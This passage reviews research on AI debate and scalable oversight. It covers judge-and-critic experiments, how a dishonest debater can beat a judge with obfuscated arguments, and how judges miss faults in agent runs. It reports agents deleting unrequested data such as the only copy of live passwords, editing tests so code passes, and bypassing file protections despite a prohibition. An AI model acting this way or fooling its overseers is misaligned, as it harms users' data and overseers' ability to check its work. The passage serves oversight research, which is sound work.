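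The critic did more than give the judge extra text to read. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which defended a separate solution. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen models and lowered the score by 5.6 points with the smaller ones.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

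Debate can fail even when models are better at checking solutions than at writing them. Models in all five pairings were better at checking, solving 60 to 74 percent of problems but judging 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly. In the two pairings where debate failed, the weaker judge was already about as good at checking as the critic, so it had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

To see whether judges checked the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78 to 100 percent of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent under consultancy but only 31 percent under debate. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67 to 53 percent.

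In one gpt-oss debate, the program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The critic identified this case but misstated what the program would print. The judge then drew up a table of checks that relied on a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger than the evidence for the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and the first alone could explain the results. A judge that copied the critic would improve when the critic was better and stay the same when it was not. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The gpt-oss judge also scored about the same under debate as under consultancy, although it checked far less. No person verified Claude Opus's classifications,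 and there were only five pairings.

Checking would matter more with a deceptive critic, because a judge that copies its critic has no protection against being misled. These critics had no incentive to mislead, so the experiment did not test that danger.

### The "Construct a tree" example

Elasky and colleagues use a problem called "Construct a tree" to illustrate how a critic helps. The program gets two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree of *n* connected points, with a single root, so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. If no such tree exists, the program must answer "No".

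The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which every other point connects directly to the root. The root's subtree has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of size 1, so the total is *n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program rejected requests only when *s* was less than *n*. With *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the correct answer was "No" because the total must be at least 5, but the program answered "Yes" and printed a star with a total of 5. It passed only 4 of the 10 hidden tests.

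Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. Elasky and colleagues report that in the debate, the critic pointed out the 2*n* − 1 minimum and supplied a failing case. After the debate, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found the error and rejected the program.

The full transcript, which Elasky and colleagues print in an appendix, does not support that account. The critic's official position was that the program was correct. It even listed *n* = 2, *s* = 2 as a test the program passed, although no such tree exists. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the 2*n* − 1 minimum and realised that the program would probably fail on this input. But it then recalled an instruction not to change its position and defended the program. The judge constructed the *n* = 3 counterexample itself and marked both participants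 wrong.

The critic may still have helped by accident. The proposer's next speech replied to "boundary condition concerns", which the critic had raised only in its preparatory reasoning. That reasoning had apparently leaked to the proposer, and perhaps to the judge.

The researchers' ARC example is similar. The critic raised a sound objection, then dropped it and endorsed the wrong grid, but the judge took up the objection and rejected the grid. Neither example weakens the average results, which come from hundreds of verdicts, but both show a judge overruling a mistaken critic. "Construct a tree" also shows a drawback of making debaters stick to a position, since the critic had found the bug but argued that there wasn't one because of its instructions.

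### Prompts, stronger judges and rebuttals

The size of debate's advantage depends heavily on how well the judge does without it. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and build their own tests. Elasky and colleagues noticed that this sometimes led judges to report bugs in correct programs, so they tried simpler instructions. They also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that was debating. The macro-F1 scores on the programming problems are below, with differences calculated before rounding.

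| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

With simpler instructions, scores under debate hardly changed, while scores under consultancy rose by up to 13 points. About half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that had made the baseline worse, and Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points more reliable. They did not repeat the ARC experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains may be inflated too. But the gpt-oss judge scored lower with simpler instructions in every protocol, partly because it produced more malformed verdicts.

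Rebuttals made almost no difference, as in the earlier experiments with model judges. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Leaving out the later speeches cut the cost of the Opus experiment from $184 to $91. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still matter in training, where debaters could learn to use them better. For labelling finished work, though, it seems enough for one model to answer, another to criticise the answer once, and the judge to decide.

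### Letting the experts reach agreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, moved further from debate by letting the expert models change their answers. Their protocol borrows from human mediation. In each turn, the two models look for the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step it depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict. In the debate version, both models have to defend their original answers throughout.

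The researchers used 620 questions from three very difficult exams, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, keeping only those on which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
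| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Better consultant alone | 64.6 |

A judge who tossed a coin between the two experts' answers would be right half the time, so debate gave these judges no useful information about which expert to believe. The comparison with the judge alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge without help had to choose among all the options on the exam rather than between two.

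Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed little. The models reached agreement on at least 96 percent of questions, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues report, the judge accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. The protocol therefore mostly tests whether two capable models can settle a question between themselves. Even then, they did slightly worse than the better model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong answer, and accuracy was about 38 percent, compared with about 57 percent when the judge read their separate arguments.

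Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest, and say that both protocols are vulnerable if the consultants are not. This is a serious limitation for oversight, since two dishonest models could agree on a falsehood and the judge would almost certainly accept it. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points for stronger ones.

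### People and models as judges

None of these three studies used human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on the same debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so the researchers could see whether it had changed their minds.

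The 507 human participants were split across five conditions, and each judged one item. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a significant improvement. With an assigned consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group had more room to improve because it began below chance and the consultancy group did not. The debate group's final accuracy was about 9 points higher, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups of fewer than 100 people.

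Two other groups read a debate before discussing it. After reading but before discussion, accuracy had risen from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other. Neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Together with the 16-point gain in the main condition, the gains average about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16 points.

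Results for model judges varied widely. The table shows accuracy in percent for models given no instruction about what to believe, with the main human group for comparison.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 (significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
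| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 (significant) |

The study's title is true of the average change but could mislead readers about accuracy. People improved more than most models, yet after the debate they were far less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma. The larger models had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training, so debate had little to add. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between debater and judge was narrow for these models and that the questions were simple factual ones. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

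To create more room for improvement, the researchers told some model judges to begin with a general belief that was true half the time. Starting accuracy then fell to about 50 percent for the larger models. Debate raised it to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9 percent for GPT-4o but made no significant difference to the others. This is a weak substitute for human error, because a model told to hold a belief may not respond to evidence as a mistaken person would.

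### Replacing human judges with models

Researchers use model judges because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and only 507 from people. But model judges are poor substitutes for people in experiments meant to predict how well people will supervise AI. When judges could not see the story, Khan and colleagues' human judges were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo after the same kind of debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people where it did not help most models. A null result with a model judge is therefore only weak evidence that debate wouldn't help a person, though a positive result doesn't guarantee that a person would benefit.

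When a developer intends to use a model as the judge, however, for example to reward another model in training, an experiment with that model tests the real system. The results still may not apply to another judge, since the same debates helped GPT-5.2 and badly misled Gemma. Carro and colleagues warn against assuming that debate's benefits for people extend to fully automated oversight in high-stakes settings.

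Carro and colleagues found that increasing the number of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any method they tried. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts in groups of three, those in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority. Discussion did help groups of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Among human judges, a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3 percent of the time after a debate, up from 45.8 percent before it.

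Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on a model judge. The developer would take a small sample of the intended tasks with known answers, test whether the critic beats the unaided judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is easy for programming problems that come with tests. For agentic work, which Elasky and colleagues plan to study next, someone would first have to establish what the agent did and whether it was acceptable. An audit on programming problems could not replace this, because a judge that can trace a short program may not be able to check a claim about a trajectory hundreds of steps long.

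## Whether question answering already shows the failures that matter

There is a good argument for staying with question answering even if agents are the main worry. People found the most serious known flaw in debate, the obfuscated argument that neither debater can fault, while debating physics problems. If ordinary questions could expose the flaw, later experiments may have failed to show it because their questions were too easy or their debates too short, and moving to agents would not fix either problem.

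### Breaking debate on purpose

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried to find rules of debate that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the problem to paying a physicist according to how good each answer looks to someone who knows no physics, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. In the team's debates, one person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one by any means available. A judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer.

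The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, a format that later became standard. They preferred physics because judges had to reason with concepts they found unfamiliar and confusing, which creates a capability gap rather than an information gap.

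Their standard of success was also unusual. They first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare the accuracy with baselines, as most later studies did. They gave this up partly because the workers rushed, and partly because debates stayed unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. They then aimed for judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time, so a small but significant advantage over a baseline would not have been enough. This target was also quicker to test, since a few lost debates can show that a set of rules doesn't work.

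The team then ran debates repeatedly. Each time the honest side lost, they worked out why and wrote a rule to prevent it. If the rules held up, they planned to try to break them with harder questions, outside testers and a bounty.

Early on, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the debate away from the weak parts of their case. Under the new rules, each debater had to split their case into a few short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest disagreement.

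Short claims made ambiguity worse. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that doesn't make the water spill over, and there is no increase if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which step was attacked later, so it can't adjust its answer. Researchers can copy a language model, but with people they had to use substitutes, such as a teammate who had read only the early rounds.

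Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, from the end of 2020, listed further flaws and fixes. Dishonest debaters could make claims that were individually true but jointly misleading, so the new rules let opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Dishonest debaters could also return to the same question indefinitely, so the rules deducted points for choosing where the debate went next. Counting wins also rewarded overconfidence. If an honest debater says a claim is 98 percent likely and the opponent says 99.99 percent, the opponent's answer looks better 98 percent of the time. The team therefore scored the accuracy of the stated probabilities.

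They found no fix for the obfuscated argument.

### An argument nobody can fault

An early example came from a problem about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both debaters. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that, ignoring friction, the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes thought this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not find a flaw in it.

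Barnes and Christiano illustrate the flaw with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody has found the primes, but a quick test shows that the number is not prime. Here is a slightly simplified version of the debate.

1. The judge asks whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. Both debaters have run the quick test and know that it does.
2. The dishonest debater says that it has none. The smaller factor would have to lie below the number's square root, so the debater splits that range into two parts that are equally likely to contain it. The debater then claims that there is no factor in the lower part and none in the upper part.
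3. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell would be able to find the factor. The honest debater has to guess which claim to challenge.
4. The dishonest debater splits the challenged part in two and makes the same pair of claims about it. If the honest debater guessed wrong, both new claims are true, and so is every claim after them.
5. After ten rounds, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having guessed right every time. It takes about a thousand rounds to reach a single candidate. The judge checks the last claim, almost certainly finds it true, and rules for the dishonest debater.

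The dishonest debater wins without knowing where the mistake is. If the judge distrusted any long argument that the opponent insisted had a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat long, correct arguments by saying the same thing.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that the quick test works. They worried more about a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true by the rules of logic. Exactly one is false either way, and the debater can defend each in the same way. Two rounds produce four claims, one of them false, and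 ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, still with only one false.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest arguments that they published had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about the final claims to side with the honest debater. They concluded that people can trust debate only when an argument is small enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few, and that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

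The evidence for this comes from a small group that was trying to break its own rules. A reader who asked whether other experts had looked for the mistakes in these arguments was told that nobody had done so systematically. Barnes has since become less certain how general the problem is. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about a newer protocol, Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims. Barnes also thought the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that drew on several independent lines of evidence. The experiments show that obfuscation can defeat debate on ordinary questions, but they don't show how often it would.

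### Irving's case for harder experiments

Geoffrey Irving, who hired Barnes at OpenAI and later co-founded the alignment research organisation Resolution, thinks most later work was "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". As a result, he said in the same discussion, too little empirical work had looked at the details. Irving wanted more debates between people, and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes asked for well-trained judges who engage deeply and get the right answer very reliably. But a study that looks for a significant advantage over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

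The criticism fits most of the experiments on reading comprehension. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, transcripts were limited to 900 words, which makes it hard to hide a mistake among hundreds of steps, and the best evidence was a quotation that software had checked. Researchers also can't learn much about the cause of errors from average accuracy. If judges are right 80 percent of the time, researchers have to read the transcripts to find out whether any of the errors came from a strategy that would fool the judges every time.

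In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving also said that current models become less accurate after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours. The interview gives no measurements, but the claim would explain why extra rounds and rebuttals helped model judges so little in earlier experiments. Another explanation is that the first exchange already contained everything the judge could use. Harder questions would help distinguish these explanations, because one exchange would less often be enough.

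Irving's remedy is a small experiment designed to reproduce an obstacle that researchers expect in more capable systems. In an example from the interview, a Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns bad habits that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Debaters trained against a fixed judge may learn similar habits, and researchers can look for these habits without a superhuman system or an agent.

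To study obfuscated arguments, researchers would need questions that debaters can answer confidently but cannot easily justify to the judge. Jacob Pfau suggested one such set in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Each question would be whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, and only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so checking the logic would not show which proof the textbook used. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof was more natural or clear. Pfau saw this as a stand-in for research advice, a fuzzy task, but every question would have a known answer.

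On this view, existing experiments are weak because their tasks are too easy and their debates too short. An experimenter who replaced exam questions with agents' trajectories but changed nothing else would still miss obfuscated arguments, and would probably pay more for each debate. They would also find it harder to repeat the cycle of finding and fixing flaws. To do this, Barnes and colleagues needed problems they fully understood. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because nobody on the team could explain the behaviour, and with other questions that turned out to have more than one defensible answer.

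### What theory has offered since

Theorists have looked for rules under which obfuscation gives no advantage. The difficulty of supervising long records of reasoning, planning and action motivated *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). Its protocol makes debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that, for a change to a large program, this would mean documenting every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

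One proposed protocol examines only a small part of an argument. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator who lies early eventually loses more than it gained by lying.

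Suppose a dishonest prover lists 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of RSA-2048. The estimator knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. The prover doesn't know which is false either, so it will most likely pick a true claim. The estimate for that claim is off by only one percentage point, so the prover earns almost nothing and the estimator can win without finding the mistake.

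The guarantee holds only if an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim and can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. The debaters must also have similar abilities. Irving explained that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, since a much stronger prover could hide things. Even then, the estimator is sure to win only on average over many questions. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected the theorem.

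Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that the protocol solved the original examples. A proof is not stable if an error in any one step overturns the conclusion.

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a protocol for the same class of stable arguments with a stronger guarantee. Honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. In the paper's main example, Alice says that most of the published papers on a subject support an assumption, and Bob checks the claim. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it when fewer than half do, Alice must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers counted as support, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If Alice claims 50 papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to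 find it. The rules let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this sensitive to error.

The number ρ measures sensitivity, and is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the argument has *d* levels of subclaims, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 checks. The paper also proves that no protocol that can only ask people for verdicts can do substantially better on these arguments. Sensitive arguments will therefore remain impractical to check unless researchers find a different way to use human judgment.

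These guarantees also assume that the judge gets the last, simple claim right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that occasional errors can be very harmful while debaters are still learning from the verdicts. On some problems, the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a constant multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. This supports Barnes's demand for very high reliability.

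The theory doesn't require the task to be a question in the everyday sense. The learnability paper treats the state of the world as a question and the right action as its answer, and the October protocol's main example is an AI agent doing social science research. But the need for stability may be a bigger obstacle with agents. The claim that every step of a 300-step run was harmless is as sensitive as possible, because one bad step makes it false. If neither debater knew which step was bad, checking one step at random would find it 1 time in 300.

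### Faults that no single step contains

The main reply to the case for staying with question answering is that a protocol could pass every question-answering test, including tests for obfuscation, and still miss faults that exist only across a series of actions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions a research agent that calculates statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then chooses to analyse the most surprising one. With 200 subgroups and no real effects, about 10 results would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. Every calculation could be correct, and a judge asked about any one of them would rightly approve it.

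A defender of question answering could reply that an honest answer to whether the agent chose the statistic after seeing the results would also reveal this fault. Barnes and Christiano made a similar argument for their work. If an AI system recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, a method that gets honest answers from it would reveal those consequences, and the supervisor could reject the plan.

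In most question answering experiments, the dataset supplies both the question and the possible answers, so the critic doesn't have to work out what to ask. A critic overseeing an agent has to notice for itself when several steps, each harmless alone, add up to a fault. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments did have to look for faults themselves, but only in one short program or puzzle solution at a time.

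Some of Irving's own remarks support the reply. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving argued that AI systems trained on tasks lasting a week or a month could still learn to carry out plans lasting years, because a long plan can be made of pieces that each take less than a week. A supervisor who judged each piece separately could approve all of them and miss the plan. Irving also described Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained mainly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements in its answers, but after some training on poetry it readily wrote racist poems. This is only indirect evidence that success with questions may not carry over to other work, because it concerns a model's behaviour rather than an oversight protocol.

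Researchers who favor staying with question answering have direct evidence that a dishonest debater can defeat a judge there, and good reason to think that most later experiments could not have detected this. They have no comparable evidence that a protocol that overcame obfuscation in question answering would also work on agent trajectories. Researchers who favor moving to agentic tasks can point out that agents already misbehave in ways other than giving wrong answers, such as editing tests so that their code always passes. Their claim that a protocol could succeed on hard questions and fail on trajectories is still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to run the same protocol on both kinds of task and include faults that no single step reveals.

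## What changes when the thing judged is a run of actions

Before researchers can run the same protocol on questions and on trajectories, they need to know which parts of the experiment change. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's software. The test checks that the software reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April, but it reads the date as 4 March.

### The same repair, judged twice

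An experimenter can turn this job into a question by asking whether the patch is correct. The judge gets the code and the failing test (*x*), the agent's patch (*a*) and the transcript of a debate about the patch (*d*). The experimenter compares the judge's verdict with a label (*y*) that records whether the patch passes a set of hidden tests. This patch passes because it makes the software read the day first.

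Suppose the agent took 60 steps to produce that patch. At step 23 it deleted a folder of old order records that was slowing the tests down. The folder was not under version control, so the deletion does not appear in the patch and nobody can restore the records. At the end, the agent truthfully reported that it had fixed the date parser and that all tests passed.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) represents a trajectory *τ* as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its tool call and what it observed. The paper distinguishes the trajectory from the judge's view of it, *V*(*τ*), which may leave steps out. The comparison of the two experiments below uses these terms and adds the time of the verdict.

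| | Patch as a question | Run as a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | Patch *a* for problem *x* | Trajectory *τ* towards goal *g* |
| What the judge sees | *x*, *a* and *d* | *g*, *V*(*τ*) and *d* |
| Time of the verdict | Once the patch is finished | After any step *t*, or before it |
| Label | *y*: the patch passes hidden tests | *y*(*g*, *τ*): the run met the goal and no step was unacceptable |

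Whether a run is labeled a success depends on the goal as well as the trajectory. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing computer tasks for pairs of closely related instructions. Swapping the two recordings in a pair matched each instruction with a run that looked complete but did the wrong task. When the researchers withheld the instructions, the model Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9 percent of the recordings successful, whether or not they had been swapped.

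### Length

The typical item in *AgentHorizon* has 121 steps. In one 115-step recording, a person designing a logo drew a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle, then recoloured and exported it correctly. Anyone who looked at the right step would notice the mistake, so the hard part for the judge is finding that step.

On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and bad runs, was 80.9 percent. It scored 68.6 percent when it had no tools and read everything in one prompt. But tools lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's score from 77.6 to 70.4 percent.

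*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy held fairly steady on runs shorter than 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges comparing two runs lost the most accuracy, probably because they had twice as much to read. Judges also tended to excuse a safety violation at the end of a run if many good steps came before it. People can't do the judging instead because agents now produce too many runs, some of them hundreds of steps long, as *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) points out.

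These results bear on how to set up a debate about agents. The judge would have to read two runs if each debater defended a different one, but might have to read very little if a critic examined a single run and pointed to a specific step, such as step 23.

### Partial observation

A judge who reads only the request, the patch and the agent's closing message cannot detect the deletion, because all three would be the same if it had never happened. Mohammadi measured how misleading scores can be in this situation. The experiment simulated a customer service desk, using scripted runs that followed the rules and copies of those runs with one fault added. In one kind of faulty run, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged.

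A 14-billion-parameter model shown only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these hidden faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all the hidden faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on clean ones. Detection therefore depends on what the judge is told to check as well as what it can see. Even when told to check each step, the model usually missed promises that the agent had invented in its reply. These were simple scripted faults, and real ones may be harder to spot.

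Partial observation is an information gap, like the hidden story in the reading comprehension experiments. A debater who has the log can quote step 23, just as debaters quoted the story. But the story contained everything relevant to the question, while a log may omit relevant facts, such as whether anyone had another copy of the order records. Irving and colleagues noted that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

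### Side effects

Hidden tests miss the deletion because they check only the patched code. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition of this kind of fault. Let *A* be the set of actions the user authorised, explicitly or by implication, and let Σ be the state of the environment. An action *op* is overeager if

*op* ∉ *A* and (ΔΣ<sub>write</sub> ≠ ∅ or ΔΣ<sub>read</sub> ∩ *R* ≠ ∅).

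In words, the user did not authorise the action, and the action either changes something or reads from *R*, a list of sensitive locations such as the folder that holds login keys. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An ordinary coding benchmark would have counted those runs as successes.

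Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the scenarios. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager actions in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs, but its scenarios were designed to provoke them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents given file management tasks changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of cases. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions and had a model continue them towards situations that invite overreach. About seven in ten of the 900 continuations received the lowest score for overreach. Most runs don't have the fault, but it seems common enough to matter.

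Judges are also bad at noticing harm or risk caused on the way to a goal. Lù and colleagues sorted failed runs into three types: those that missed the main objective, those that misunderstood the instruction, and those that achieved the goal but caused harm or risk along the way. All their main judges were worst at identifying the third type. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a run that completed a project update but posted it to a channel read by the whole organisation.

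### Steps that nobody can undo

If a judge marks an exam question wrongly, the experimenter loses one data point. In an agentic task, even a correct verdict can come too late. If an agent deletes records at step 23 and the judge objects only after step 60, the records are already gone. The judge therefore has to evaluate irreversible steps before their consequences are visible.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts with and without hindsight in a text game about household chores. In a typical task, the agent must heat a mug before putting it on a table. Six models scored actions taken at points where an easier step, such as putting the cold mug down, was tempting. All of these actions came from runs that later succeeded. One model, JEV, gave them an average score of 0.41 out of 1 when it saw only the run so far, and 0.59 when it saw the whole run.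 The other five also gave higher scores with hindsight. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that part of the increase may simply reflect the successful ending.

They then varied the question while showing JEV the whole run. When they asked whether each action had helped achieve the goal, JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that did nothing. The gap was only 0.05 when they asked whether the task would succeed after each action. The wording also affected training. A small agent trained on final results alone completed 72.8 percent of tasks. Adding JEV's answers to the first question raised this to 82.9 percent, while adding its answers to the second lowered it to 69.3 percent. The two questions worked about equally well when JEV saw only the run so far.

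Nobody can examine every step in advance, so someone has to choose which ones to examine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes two measures that could help even when the user's goal is unclear. Relative reachability penalises an action that makes desirable states harder to reach, so it should penalise deleting the only copy of a folder but not editing a file under version control. Attainable utility preservation penalises an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

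Another option is to let the agent choose when to ask for oversight. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent either acts or asks at each step, while the supervisor either trusts it or oversees it. The supervisor can change the action only if the agent asks and the supervisor chooses to oversee. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to represent settings where forced intervention is too burdensome. In such a setting, if the shop's agent treats the deletion as routine housekeeping, it won't ask, and no judge will review the deletion.

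### What the request left open

Qu and colleagues' definition depends on *A*, the set of authorised actions, which users rarely write down. The programmer asked for a fix to a failing test and didn't mention order records. Whether clearing them out was acceptable depends on facts about the shop and on what the programmer would have said if asked.

An experimenter could remove the doubt by listing what the agent is allowed to touch, but this changes how the agent behaves. Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt spelled out the authorised scope, but took them in 17.1 percent of otherwise identical runs without that passage. An experiment that makes *A* explicit therefore has a clear label but may have few faults left to judge.

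Sometimes it is unclear whether the user wants any action at all. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. If the programmer had asked why the date test was failing, even the correct patch would have been an unrequested change. Clearer instructions help some models more than others. When a file in the project explicitly prohibited bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 continued.

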